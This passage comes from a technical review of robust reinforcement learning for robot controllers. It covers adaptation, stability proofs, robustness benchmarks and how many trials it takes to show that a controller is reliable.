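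If the designer gave a reward of 1 for staying upright and averaged it over the three original floors, the fast controller would score 0.9 and the other two would each score 1. Choosing by the plain average would then also rule out the fast controller, but the moderate and gentle controllers would tie.

### RAMU: invented changes to recorded data

Domain randomisation and SPiDR require a simulator with adjustable parameters. Queeney and Benosman's method, RAMU ("risk-averse model uncertainty"), uses data from only one system, which could be a real machine. For each recorded step from s to s′, it invents five alternative next states:

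s̃ = s + (s′ − s)(1 + x), with x between −0.2 and 0.2, drawn separately for each state variable.

If the pole turned by 1° in the recording, it might turn by 0.9° or 1.15° in the alternatives. The program estimates the future return from each alternative, sorts the five estimates and takes a weighted average. Queeney and Benosman give the worst estimate a weight of 46% and the best 6%, compared with 20% each in an ordinary average. The program treats the safety cost in the same way, with the most weight on the highest estimate.

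Queeney and Benosman prove that this calculation is equivalent to a worst case in which an opponent changes the probabilities of the different dynamics. As with rectangular sets, the opponent can choose them separately for every state and action. The invented changes are also proportional to the recorded motion, so the formula assigns no uncertainty to a machine at rest, even though a gust of wind could push it.

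In tests with altered dynamics, RAMU stayed within the safety limit in 80% of cases, compared with 51% for the same algorithm without it. A version that gave all five alternatives equal weight reached 74%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on varied transitions, and a smaller part from giving more weight to the bad ones.

### A noise floor in a learned model

A designer can also keep a learned model of the dynamics from understating its uncertainty. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts the next state and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. When it is trained on data from a simulator without noise, its noise estimate may fall close to zero, and the controller then plans as if the predictions were exact. To prevent this, Charvet, Jensen and Murray-Smith (2021) set a lower limit on the model's noise estimate in *Learning Robust Controllers via Probabilistic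 Model-Based Policy Search*.

They argue that a small change in φ moves the next state only slightly. If a change of size δ moves it by at most Kδ, then a noise floor σ covers changes up to σ/K. On the cart-pole, each newton of push changes the angular velocity by about 0.029 radians per second, so a floor of 0.01 would cover an error of about a third of a newton.

This reasoning covers only one step. The assumed noise is independent from step to step, but a weak motor causes errors in the same direction every time, and these can accumulate. On Doyle's system, training with more process noise made the controller less robust. If the floor is too high, the uncertainty grows with every predicted step until the model's predictions are no longer useful for control.

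Charvet and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated pendulum, with ten training runs for each setting. They trained the controllers without noise, then added sensor noise and changed the physical parameters. The table gives the median return and its standard deviation for controllers trained without a floor and with a floor of 0.1.

| Size of the change | No floor | Floor of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
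| 0 | −166 ± 1,736 | −163 ± 26 |
| 0.1 | −186 ± 290 | −167 ± 46 |
| 0.15 | −291 ± 259 | −247 ± 75 |
| 0.2 | −538 ± 191 | −420 ± 76 |

The floor clearly improved the median return only under the larger changes. It most affected the spread of returns, which shrank even when the dynamics had not changed, because some training runs without a floor had failed to produce a working controller. Much of the benefit was therefore more dependable training, and the gain in robustness to changed dynamics was smaller.

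## Can a controller stay reliable by adapting or by a proof of stability?

A fixed controller applies the same rule for every value of φ, so it has to compromise. In the earlier slippery-floor example, measuring the grip roughly doubled the walking robot's average score. An adaptive controller estimates φ from the robot's motion. For example, if the usual command produces less acceleration than expected, the robot may be carrying a load. OpenAI's robot hand apparently learned to make such estimates without being explicitly trained to, because its network had memory. Other methods train the estimator separately.

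### Rapid motor adaptation

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, introduced rapid motor adaptation for a four-legged robot. Training takes place in simulation and has two stages:

1. **The controller.** The simulator supplies 17 quantities: the load's mass and position, the strength of each motor, and the friction and height of the ground. One network compresses them into eight numbers, z. Another network takes z, the robot's state and its previous command, and chooses the next command. Reinforcement learning trains the two networks together.
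2. **The estimator.** A third network learns to predict z from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. This is ordinary supervised learning, because the simulator provides the correct z.

On the real robot, the estimator updates z ten times per second, while the controller issues 100 commands per second. In the second stage of training, the simulated robot walks using the estimator's predictions of z, including the bad ones. If it used the correct z instead, it would walk well in nearly every recording, and the estimator's training data would include few stumbles.

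The estimator predicts z instead of the 17 quantities because different combinations of them can have the same effect on the robot's motion. The history then can't tell them apart, but the controller doesn't need to know which combination is the true one. In simulated tests, a version that estimated the physical quantities did much worse:

| Controller | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Receives the true z | 76.2% |
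| Rapid motor adaptation | 73.5% |
| Fixed, trained with domain randomisation | 62.4% |
| Estimates the physical quantities | 56.5% |
| Rapid motor adaptation with the estimator off | 52.1% |

Adaptation closed about four fifths of the gap between the fixed controller and the fully informed one. But even the fully informed controller, which knew φ, failed in almost a quarter of runs. A poor estimate can also be worse than none, since the version that estimated physical quantities was less reliable than the fixed controller.

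The real robot weighed 12 kg and its controller had trained with loads of up to 6 kg, but Kumar and colleagues report a high success rate with loads of up to 12 kg. With the estimator off, the robot rarely fell when carrying more than 8 kg, but it didn't move forward. The adaptive robot crossed an oily patch in 90% of runs and walked down the steps of a hiking trail in 70%. The indoor tests had only about five trials each.

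### Newer adaptive controllers

*DexFormer* (2026) lists later versions of the method for two-legged robots, arms and hands. It also describes a different approach that feeds the history directly to a single network, without a separate estimator.

In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) trained an estimator to recognise extra weight and restricted joints on a four-legged robot. It needs about 0.4 seconds of motion. They ran ten real trials for each condition, with the change present from the start:

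| Change | Success without adaptation | Success with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 kg load | 30% | 70% |
| 5 kg load | 0% | 50% |
| One leg restricted to 30% of its joint range | 20% | 80% |
| One leg restricted to 10% of its joint range | 0% | 30% |

This comparison favours adaptation, because the controller without adaptation received an incorrect description, that of a normal robot. A fixed controller trained to work without a description might have done better. Adaptation was also far from reliable, even though the 5 kg load was within the training range.

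*Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) included fixed controllers in its comparison. The tests added a 15 kg load to a simulated 19 kg two-legged robot, or reduced ground friction to 0.25. The table gives the share of 10-second stretches the robot completed without failure, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | 15 kg load | Low friction |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, trained on loads up to 3 kg and friction of at least 0.4 | 3% | 54% |
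| Fixed, trained on loads up to 20 kg and friction of at least 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| Rapid motor adaptation, same wide ranges | 70% | 95% |
| Retrained with physical parameters fitted to recordings | 96% | 0% |
| Retrained in a learned model of the dynamics | 97% | 99% |

The fixed controller trained on the wide ranges walked on its knees. This kept it stable over the whole range, but it scored zero because Dai and colleagues required upright walking. The controller trained with rapid motor adaptation on the same ranges mostly stayed upright. The method with fitted parameters failed on slippery ground because it estimated the friction as 0.89.

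Retraining in a learned model worked best, but it needs about 30 minutes of recordings from the changed robot. In five real-robot trials with the load and five on oil, the original controller failed every time, while the retrained one succeeded four times with the load and every time on oil. Retraining suits a lasting change that the robot can survive long enough to record, but it can't help when a load lands on the robot mid-stride.

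### When adaptation comes too late

Even a fast estimator needs to observe some motion after the dynamics change. In the simulated tests by Kumar and colleagues, the parameters changed about once every 100 steps, so the 50-step history mixed motion from before and after a change about 40% of the time. A shorter history drops the old motion sooner but contains less evidence. Li and colleagues found that their estimates improved with histories of up to about 50 steps, but they chose 20 steps as a compromise between accuracy and efficiency.

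Some failures happen before a controller can adapt. If a 1-metre pole on a cart starts at rest, leaning 4°, and the cart receives no push, the pole passes the 12° limit after about 0.44 seconds. A controller that needs half a second to recognise a changed motor would react too late. Kumar and colleagues report such failures when their robot fell suddenly on stairs or caught several legs on rocks, and suggest adding cameras so that it can detect these hazards in advance.

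The robot may also have to risk a fall to learn how much grip the floor has. In the slippery-floor example, a speed of 0.4 is safe on every floor, so if falls are the only sign of poor grip, walking at that speed reveals nothing about the grip. To find out whether a speed of 1 is safe, the robot has to try it, and on the wide range of floors it would fall 19% of the time. Adaptation works better when trouble has harmless early signs, such as a foot sliding a little before the robot loses its balance.

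When the dynamics fall outside the training range, neither the estimator nor the controller has been trained with the correct estimate. The results with 12 kg loads show that performance doesn't necessarily collapse at the edge of the range, but the method doesn't guarantee how far beyond it the controller will keep working.

### Extremum seeking

Extremum seeking is a feedback law that corrects commands without a model and without estimating φ. It makes the commands oscillate, measures how a cost J responds, and drifts in the direction that lowers the cost. Saxena, Fierro and Scheinker (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation under Distribution Shift*, combined a bounded version of it with a learned controller. In its basic form, command number i is

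u_i = √(αω_i) cos(ω_i t + kJ).

α and ω_i set the size and speed of the oscillation, and k sets the strength of the correction. Each command has its own frequency, which keeps its effect on J separate from the others'. When a movement raises J, the term kJ speeds up the cosine and the movement ends sooner; when a movement lowers J, the cosine slows down and the movement lasts longer. If each command sets a velocity, the system drifts down the slope of J at an average rate of kα/2 times the slope. Each command never exceeds √(αω_i), however large J becomes.

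If the motor multiplies the command by g, the drift is proportional to g². So a weak motor slows the correction, but even one that runs backwards doesn't reverse it.

The tests used a simulated Fetch robot arm, which had to push a block to within 5 cm of a goal or pick it up and carry it there. The learned controller was trained on a table with a friction coefficient of 1.0 and goals that stayed still during each run. In the tests, it moved the arm to the block and, if necessary, grasped it. Extremum seeking then took over, starting from the controller's last command.

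For the pushing task, Saxena and colleagues divided the table into patches with friction coefficients of 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. In their example run, the learned controller lost contact with the block on the highest-friction patch. Extremum seeking alone pushed the block off the table because it couldn't find a useful starting direction. The two combined reached the goal, and in another run they followed a goal that moved in a small circle. The pick-and-place test also used a moving goal, which changes the task rather than the dynamics.

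Saxena and colleagues show example runs in which the combination works where each part fails alone, but they give no success rates for these changed conditions, with or without extremum seeking.

Saxena and colleagues also prove that extremum seeking brings the block as close to the goal as desired, if the oscillations are fast enough and kα/2 exceeds the sum of a bound on friction and the goal's speed. The proof assumes that the commands can move the block directly in any direction. But a gripper that is only pushing can't pull the block back, and it has no control over the block once it loses contact. The researchers plan to let the learned controller take over again when that happens.

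Extremum seeking follows the local slope of the cost, so it can be slow or settle on a poor solution when there are many commands to adjust. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) therefore proposes using it only when the learned controller faces conditions unlike its training data. The example is a simulated particle accelerator with 22 adjustable magnets. A network compresses each measured beam profile into three numbers, and the program switches to extremum seeking if they are too far from the centre of the training data. As one magnet moved by up to a metre, this distance rose from roughly 2–4 to 5–6. The designer still has to choose the threshold, and the program can react only after the change has affected the beam.

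### Contraction metrics

Instead of adapting, a designer can try to prove that the system always returns to its intended path. Take the one-variable system ẋ = ax + u and a path x* that the command u* would produce. Under the controller u = u* − k(x − x*), the deviation e = x − x* satisfies

ė = −(k − a)e,

so it shrinks exponentially at the rate λ = k − a if k > a. If the model mispredicts ẋ by at most d, the deviation eventually settles at no more than d/λ.

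With several variables, the ordinary distance from the path can grow before it shrinks. A drone that is off course, for example, has to tilt away from its intended attitude in order to return. A contraction metric is a matrix M(x) that weights the variables so that the weighted distance between neighbouring trajectories, √(eᵀMe), shrinks at a rate of at least λ from the start. If the weights given by M lie between m₁ and m₂, the ordinary distance satisfies

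‖e(t)‖ ≤ √(m₂/m₁) ‖e(0)‖ exp(−λt).

In *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness*, Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran (2026) aimed for λ = 0.5 per second and weights between 0.1 and 10. With these values, the bound on a deviation starts at ten times the deviation's initial size and takes 4.6 seconds to fall back to that size.

Their method first fits a network to recorded motion, to predict how the state changes. It then alternates between two kinds of training:

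- A second network learns to produce M(x). Its training penalises violations of the contraction condition, which the program calculates from the learned dynamics and the current controller.
- The controller trains with PPO on the reward 1/(1 + eᵀMe).

A deviation of size 1 gives a reward of 0.09 in a direction with weight 10, but 0.91 in a direction with weight 0.1. The metric thus affects the controller only through the reward, and nothing forces the controller to be contracting.

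Cho and colleagues prove that, if a contracting controller exists, the controller with the highest expected return eventually brings the system back to the path. They guarantee that it does so exponentially fast only for a discount factor below exp(2λ′Δt) − 1, where Δt is the time step and λ′ is smaller than λ. For their wheeled robot, with ten commands per second, this limit is less than 0.11, but they trained with a discount factor of 0.99. Both results also assume that training finds the best controller, which PPO may not do.

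The table gives the total deviation in four simulations, relative to the initial deviation. Plain PPO used the same reward without the metric. C3M, an earlier method, trains the controller directly to satisfy the contraction condition.

| Vehicle | Contraction-aware | Plain PPO | C3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.07 | 1.56 | 1.06 |
| Aircraft moving in a vertical plane | 7.49 | 12.7 | 29.6 |
| Landing drone | 2.47 | 2.64 | 2.63 |
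| Quadrotor | 5.55 | 5.84 | 6.97 |

The improvement over plain PPO is larger than the statistical uncertainty only for the car and the aircraft. When Cho and colleagues fitted the dynamics to a much smaller set of recordings, the car's total deviation rose to 1.47 with their method and to 10.8 with C3M. This tests robustness to a poor model in the design, not to a shift in dynamics, because the controller still trained and ran on the same simulated car.

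Tests on three real robots included a dynamics shift from simulation to reality. The contraction-aware controller tracked best on a wheeled robot, a flapping-wing drone and a six-legged robot. Each comparison used one path and five starting positions, and none of the controllers had trained with domain randomisation.

### From model error to a probabilistic bound

Conformal calibration turns measured model errors into a bound that holds with a stated probability. The procedure has three steps:

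1. Record N calibration runs that played no part in fitting the model.
2. For each run, find the largest difference between the actual and predicted rates of change.
3. Add an infinite value to these N errors and take the 1 − ε quantile, Q.

If the next run is exchangeable with the N calibration runs, meaning that every ordering of the N + 1 runs is equally likely, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the N + 1 errors. The probability that this error exceeds Q is therefore at most ε. For ε = 0.05, Q is finite only if there are at least 19 calibration runs.

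A contracting controller with a model error of at most Q has a weighted deviation that settles below √m₂ Q/λ, as in the one-variable example. Cho and colleagues extend this to the learned controller by assuming that its total tracking error is lower. Their published inequality divides the square root of the summed squared deviations by the number of steps. For any deviation that stays bounded, this ratio goes to zero on long runs, so the inequality holds whatever Q is. Dividing by the square root of the number of steps instead gives a useful result. With a probability of at least 1 − ε,

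long-run root-mean-square weighted deviation ≤ √m₂ Q/λ.

With the values above, the ordinary root-mean-square deviation is at most 20Q. For a robot whose state is just its position, a prediction error of 5 centimetres per second would allow a typical deviation of up to 1 metre.

The most important assumption is that the calibration runs resemble the runs in use. If the robot carried no load during calibration and carries 5 kg in use, its errors may all exceed Q, and the stated probability no longer applies. Calibration can cover varying loads if every run, in calibration and in use, draws its load independently from the same distribution. The guarantee then holds on average over that distribution, but it may still fail on every run with a particular load.

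The theorem also requires the calibration errors to be exchangeable with the errors made under the contracting controller, which the designer has only assumed to exist. Errors recorded with a different controller may come from states where the model's accuracy is different.

### A small deviation is not yet a success

A bound on the average deviation can't rule out a brief failure. If a cart-pole's angle has a root-mean-square value of 2° over 500 steps, the pole could have spent 13 of those steps at 12°. A bound on the long-run average rules out even less, because the effect of any single excursion on the average shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer.

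Staying close to the path also doesn't ensure a high reward or a completed task. The two-legged robot that walked on its knees was stable but failed the requirement. A robot that follows its path perfectly also fails if the path leads into a wall. Straying from the path doesn't necessarily prevent a robot from reaching its destination.

A stability proof guarantees success if following the path completes the task and the proof bounds the robot's largest deviation from that path. Suppose a robot succeeds whenever it stays within 0.5 metres of its path. If a proof shows that its largest deviation is at most 0.4 metres with 95% probability, the robot will succeed with at least 95% probability under the proof's assumptions. Adaptation has no comparable guarantee, but it can be trained and tested directly on whether the robot completes its task.

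## How do the methods compare when tested on the same changes?

Most of the results so far come from researchers who tested their own methods on tasks, changes and baselines they chose. A comparison is fairer if every controller faces the same changes. RobustRLlib, the library that Chen and colleagues released in October 2026, allows such a comparison of 17 robust methods. Two earlier benchmarks, RRLS and Robust-Gymnasium, each compared four.

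### How RobustRLlib tests a controller

The library contains 23 algorithms: six standard ones, 15 robust ones and two that combine robustness with a safety limit. Some learn online by trying out commands in a simulator, while others learn offline from about a million recorded steps. Chen and colleagues usually trained each algorithm five times with different random seeds, froze the controllers and ran each one for 20 episodes per test condition.

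The tests cover 273 changed conditions. The main test has 220, most of which alter one physical property at a time in simulated walking, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks. Another 44 apply different kinds of disturbance to a one-legged hopping robot, and the last nine include combinations of changes. For the walking and hopping robots, the mildest changes alter gravity, the body's shape or the motors' strength by 10%, and the most severe by 40%.

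The score puts the mean return on a common scale:

score = 100 × (mean return − low reference) / (high reference − low reference).

For the hopping robot, the low reference is a random controller's return of −20, and the high reference is an expert controller's return of 3,234, so one point equals about 33 units of return.

### A lead that halves as the changes grow

Over the 220 conditions, 14 robust methods scored higher on average than the six standard ones at every level of severity. Their lead shrank from 10.3 points under the mildest changes to 5.1 under the most severe, as the scores of both groups fell. The gap would also halve if both groups lost half their score, so the smaller lead doesn't necessarily mean that robust training loses its relative advantage.

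Part of the robust methods' lead comes from the learning algorithms they build on, so Chen and colleagues also compared each method with its base algorithm where a matching one was available. The table gives the average lead in points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Type of method | Lead over its own base algorithm | Lead over all six standard algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changes the learning rule | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 |
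| Online, changes the training environment | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 |
| Offline, changes the learning rule | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 |
| Offline, changes the data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 |
| Offline, generates possible futures | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 |

The methods in the last row have the largest lead over the standard group, but that lead shrinks by three quarters when they are compared with IQL, the standard algorithm they all build on. For the online methods, the lead shrinks by less than half.

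Even the comparison with the base algorithm is not entirely fair. ATLA, which trains a controller while an opponent falsifies its sensor readings, ran for about 5 million training steps, while its base algorithm, PPO, ran for 2 million. The ATLA-SA variant also has a memory of the last 100 steps, which the PPO baseline lacks. Chen and colleagues kept these settings because the original ATLA experiments used them, but some of the gain over PPO may come from the longer training or the memory.

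Domain randomisation had a different handicap, a narrow training range. For the walking and hopping robots, Chen and colleagues varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by only 10% in training, so every level of change above the mildest lay outside that range. The results show how well narrow randomisation extends to larger changes, but they don't show how a controller trained on the full 40% range would have done.

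### Does a method work best against the change it was designed for?

The 44 test conditions for the hopping robot separate the sources of disturbance, which include noisy or falsified sensor readings, altered commands, weaker motors, pushes of 60 newtons and delays of up to 16 milliseconds. Among the online methods, domain randomisation performed best under changed dynamics and ATLA-SA performed best under disturbed sensor readings, as their designs would suggest. But domain randomisation also performed best under delayed commands, although its training did not vary the delay, and ATLA-SA performed best under altered commands. The best offline method depended on the source of disturbance.

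Chen and colleagues conclude that a method's stated target doesn't fully predict its strengths. The target still helps predict them, since both leading online methods did best on the type of change they target, and the strongest families under changed dynamics in the main test were ones that target dynamics. All 44 conditions use the same robot, so the ranking may differ on other robots.

### Several changes at once

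Chen and colleagues ran the combined tests on the strongest online method, ATLA-SA, and the strongest offline one, RORL, which makes a controller less sensitive to small changes in its readings. The tasks were the hopping robot and a simulated arm that pushes an object to a goal. With all changes active, both methods scored less than half of their nominal scores.

On the hopping robot, a delay of 8 to 16 milliseconds lowered the score by about two thirds, because a late command makes the robot fall. On the arm, moving the goal lowered the score by about a quarter. Changes to the dynamics lowered scores more than either the delay or the moved goal.

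That last result depends on the sizes of the changes. The masses of the arm's parts ranged from 0.03 to 32 times their normal values, and the damping of its joints from 0.02 to 1,800 times. These ranges come from the robot-arm experiment by Peng and colleagues, with the original limits raised to the power 2.5, so a factor of 4 became 32. An arm with 1,800 times its normal damping may be unable to do the task under any controller. The dynamics test also changed several properties together, while the delay test changed only the timing.

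The choice of methods also matters, because ATLA-SA and RORL both train against disturbed readings. Domain randomisation, which did best among the online methods under changed dynamics and delays, was not part of the combined test and might have lost less.

### A drawer that opens at too high a cost

Chen and colleagues ran the most informative test for choosing between reward and reliability, in which a simulated Franka robot arm has to pull open a drawer. A run succeeds if the drawer opens by more than 30 centimetres. The arm also accumulates a penalty for straining its joints against their limits, which should total less than 20 per run. They tested each method under 14 changes in friction, mass, stiffness, damping or delay, all outside the training ranges, with three training seeds and 128 episodes per condition.

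| Method | Drawer opened | Joint cost within budget |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with domain randomisation | 99.6% | 0% |
| SPiDR | 99.6% | 84% |

The performance figure here is a success rate, and it misses failures because its definition of success leaves out the joints, not because it averages returns. If a run has to meet both requirements, domain randomisation succeeds in 0% of runs and SPiDR in 83.6% to 84%, depending on whether the same runs failed both.

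SPiDR was trained with the cost and its limit, while PPO with domain randomisation was trained on the reward alone, with no incentive to protect the joints. The comparison therefore does not directly test which method is more robust. A closer comparison would give both methods the same limit. In their original SPiDR experiments, As and colleagues did this and found that controllers trained with ordinary randomisation met the limit in simulation but exceeded it on real robots.

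SPiDR's 84% also shows that its objective still differs from what the test measures. SPiDR limits the expected cost, plus a penalty for uncertainty, rather than the probability of exceeding the budget. For example, a controller with a cost of 10 in 84% of runs and 60 in the rest has an expected cost of 18, so it meets a limit of 20 on average but exceeds it in 16% of runs.

### Walking under delay

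The other robot tested was a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. Chen and colleagues measured its return under five changes: a slippery floor, 50% more mass, a shifted centre of mass, noisy motors and a delay of 80 milliseconds. Separately, they measured how often it stayed upright for 20 seconds when its commands arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late. The two controllers with the highest returns kept it upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of the delayed runs.

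The return and reliability measures came from different conditions, so the difference in rankings doesn't establish that the two measures favor different controllers. Under the delays alone, SPiDR had both the highest return and the highest survival rate. The high-scoring controllers may have coped well with the other four changes and badly with delay. Averaging over all five changes would hide that weakness, even if the average were of success rates.

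### A vision-language-action model

Chen and colleagues also tested π0.5, a vision-language-action model (a large network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot commands). They fine-tuned it on demonstrations of a two-armed robot inserting a battery into a computer mouse. At the largest changes tested, the model kept 95% of its nominal performance under altered gravity but only 33% when the images were blurred.

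The size of a disturbance did not reliably predict its effect. Blur altered the image by only 13%. Changing the brightness altered it seven times as much but had almost no effect, probably because the edges of the objects stayed visible.

Performance here means how closely the robot's joints followed a recorded demonstration. The figures don't measure how often the robot inserted the battery, because it can follow the recording closely and still miss the slot by a millimetre, or take another path and succeed. Blur also changes the robot's visual input but not the dynamics, so this test mainly shows that robustness to physical changes doesn't imply robustness to visual ones.

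### The ranking depends on the measure

*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the choice of measure can matter. It compares five algorithms on five simulated robots, each with three uncertain masses or friction values. The researchers trained each algorithm ten times for 5 million steps and tested the controllers on a regular grid of these values. One score uses the lowest return on the grid, and the other uses the average. Both scores are scaled so that the standard algorithm TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3, which searches for the worst parameters during training, gets 1.

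| Method | Worst-case score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 |
| Robust adversarial learning (RARL) | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Opponent alters the commands (NR-MDP) | −0.58 | −0.58 |

M2TD3 had the best worst-case performance and domain randomisation had the best average performance, so each method led on the measure it optimises. RARL improved worst-case performance but fell below TD3 on average, which is a poor trade if the worst-case systems are rare.

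RARL and NR-MDP were at a disadvantage because their opponents apply forces or alter commands, while the tests changed masses and friction. M2TD3 and domain randomisation trained on exactly the parameters and ranges used in the tests. TD3 trained only on the nominal robot. The nominal hopping robot was not among the test systems, because its torso has a mass of 3.53 and the tests covered only 0.1 to 3.0. A high score on RRLS therefore mostly reflects covering the test range in training, while RobustRLlib's main test often goes beyond the training range.

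Differences between training runs also make the ranking less certain. On the task where a humanoid has to stand up, scores are scaled so that M2TD3's worst-case lead over TD3 equals 1, but M2TD3's own scores had a spread of 3.3. When Dai and colleagues tested rapid motor adaptation with a 15 kg load, its success rate had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points across three training runs, so one unusually good or bad run could have changed the average considerably.

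### Changes in training or only in testing?

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of disturbances than RRLS. It offers more than 60 tasks in which sensor readings, rewards, commands or the environment itself can change at random or be changed by an opponent. Some tests apply the disturbance during both training and testing, and others apply it only during testing.

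Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 was added to the readings or commands of a simulated running robot. PPO's performance fell quickly as the noise grew, and fell most when PPO had been trained without noise. This agrees with the experiments on domain randomisation, although noise is not the same as a lasting change in the dynamics.

Gu and colleagues tested their robust methods only on environment changes that were also present in training. One method, OMPO, did much worse when gravity and wind varied, or when the robot's torso and foot changed length, than in a constant environment. This result measures how well OMPO learns in a varying environment, not how well it handles changes absent from training. Other robust methods were tested on different tasks, so the results don't support a single ranking.

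Disturbances don't always hurt performance. PCRPO, an algorithm with a safety limit, performed better with disturbances during training than without them. In another test, false sensor readings chosen by a language model hurt a four-legged robot's performance more than uniform random noise did. Random tests can therefore miss weaknesses that a deliberate search would find.

Both suites are still new. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey, reports that they are less widely adopted than general robustness libraries in machine learning. Most papers that introduce a new method still use their own tests.

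### Do simulated results hold on real machines?

All of these benchmarks run in simulators, and a small difference there can become a large one on hardware. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) presents a method that disturbs a humanoid's joint torques during training. When the researchers imitated the gap between simulation and reality inside a simulator, the method's success rate dropped 1.3 percentage points, from 99.7% to 98.4%, compared with a drop of 4.6 points for domain randomisation. They then ran the controllers on a real robot under harder conditions, including new feet that were each 3 kg heavier. On rough ground, the robot fell with every controller trained by domain randomisation and with none trained by the new method.

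As and colleagues found a similar pattern. SPiDR and RAMU, the method that adds artificial changes to recorded data, performed about equally well on standard simulated tasks. A real four-legged robot completed all its trials without a fall when controlled by SPiDR, but with RAMU it followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. RAMU used its default settings, so tuning might have reduced the difference.

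Simulation can predict which changes in dynamics will make a controller fail. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) tested a learned controller for a boat that collects floating waste, under 14 conditions with 15 goals each. The researchers ran all 210 trials both in simulation and on the water. Two conditions caused failures in both settings, and each involved actuators that differed strongly from those in training. Under the other twelve, the boat reached every goal in simulation and missed only one on the water. These results come from one slow-moving boat and don't show whether simulation ranks different controllers correctly.

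### What the scores can't settle

RobustRLlib's main score averages over conditions that the designers chose, so it depends on the distribution of dynamics those conditions imply. For the walking robots, gravity that is 40% too weak counts as much as gravity that is 10% too weak, although gravity on Earth varies by only about half a percent. A user who cares about worn motors would have to weight the conditions differently, which might change the ranking of the methods.

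Severity levels are not comparable across tasks. At the most severe level, a walking robot's motors lose or gain 40% of their strength, while the motors of a simulated ball in one of the mazes lose 95%. For a robot arm that reaches for a target, cutting a motor to a tenth of its normal strength counts as a milder change than doubling its strength, because the levels depend on how far the strength multiplier is from 1. The fall from 10.3 to 5.1 points is an average across all these scales.

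The mean return also doesn't show the success rate. Five training runs with 20 episodes each give 100 episodes per method and condition, enough for a rough estimate of the success rate, but the main results include only the mean return.

None of these benchmarks compares the same learner trained once for expected reward and once for the probability of success. The existing methods differ in their training data, memory, number of steps and base algorithm as well as their objectives, so their rankings can't isolate the effect of the objective. The drawer task would suit an experiment that trains three copies of PPO on the same random drawers for the same number of steps. The first would receive the usual reward, the second a reward of 1 for each run that opens the drawer within the joint budget, and the third the usual reward minus the joint cost. If the third did as well as the second, any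 improvement over the first would come from including the joints in the objective, not from training on the probability of success.

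## How many trials does it take to show that a controller is reliable?

In the main RobustRLlib tests, each trained controller ran for only 20 episodes per condition. If a controller succeeded in all 20, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The number of runs needed for a convincing test depends mostly on how rare failures have to be.

### Tests without a failure

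Each run is like the toss of a biased coin: it fails with a fixed but unknown probability. Let p be the highest failure rate that the user will tolerate. As with the random systems in scenario design, a worse controller gets through N independent runs without a failure with a probability below (1 − p)^N. To keep the chance of wrongly accepting it at or below δ, the user needs

N ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − p).

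The table gives results for δ = 0.05, or 95% confidence. The last column assumes cart-pole runs of 500 steps, each lasting 10 seconds on a real machine.

| Tolerated failure rate | Runs without a failure | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 10 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 8 hours |
| One in a million | About 3 million | 347 days |

For small p, it takes about 3/p trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a controller's failure probability is below p. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) considers a car maker for whom one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To show at the same confidence level that its car crashes less than once per 100 million miles, the company would need about 300 million miles without a crash.

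The formula assumes that the user finalized the controller before the test (scenario design covers controllers chosen using the same runs). It also assumes that every run draws new dynamics parameters from the distribution D. Suppose a manufacturer tests ten machines 100 times each and sees no failures. If each machine either always works or always fails, the 1,000 runs contain only ten independent draws, and up to 26% of all machines could still be faulty.

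### Tests with some failures

A test that allows no failures often rejects good controllers. One with a failure rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 runs. The Clopper–Pearson bound extends the rule to tests with k failures. It is the value of p for which

Σ C(N, j) p^j (1 − p)^(N − j) = δ, summed over j from 0 to k,

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the N runs. The left side is the probability of at most k failures, so at any higher failure rate, a result this good would have a probability below δ. Two failures in 100 runs give an upper bound of 6.2% at 95% confidence.

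A common shortcut is to treat the observed failure rate as normally distributed and add 1.645 standard errors to get a 95% upper bound. For two failures in 100 runs, this gives only 4.3%. With no failures, the estimated standard error is 0, so the bound is 0 even after a single run. If the true failure rate is 1%, 37% of all 100-run tests contain no failures, so the bound is too low at least 37% of the time instead of 5%. The estimated standard error is also 0 if every run fails, which wrongly implies certainty that the controller always fails.

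GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, use Clopper–Pearson bounds for this reason. They calculate how many runs it takes to show, with 90% confidence, that a controller fails at most 5% of the time:

| Failures seen | Runs needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 3 | 132 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

A controller with a true failure rate of 1% passes the 45-run test 64% of the time and the 132-run test, which allows three failures, 96% of the time. The number of runs needed for a controller to pass reliably rises steeply as its true failure rate approaches the limit.

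### CORE-RL

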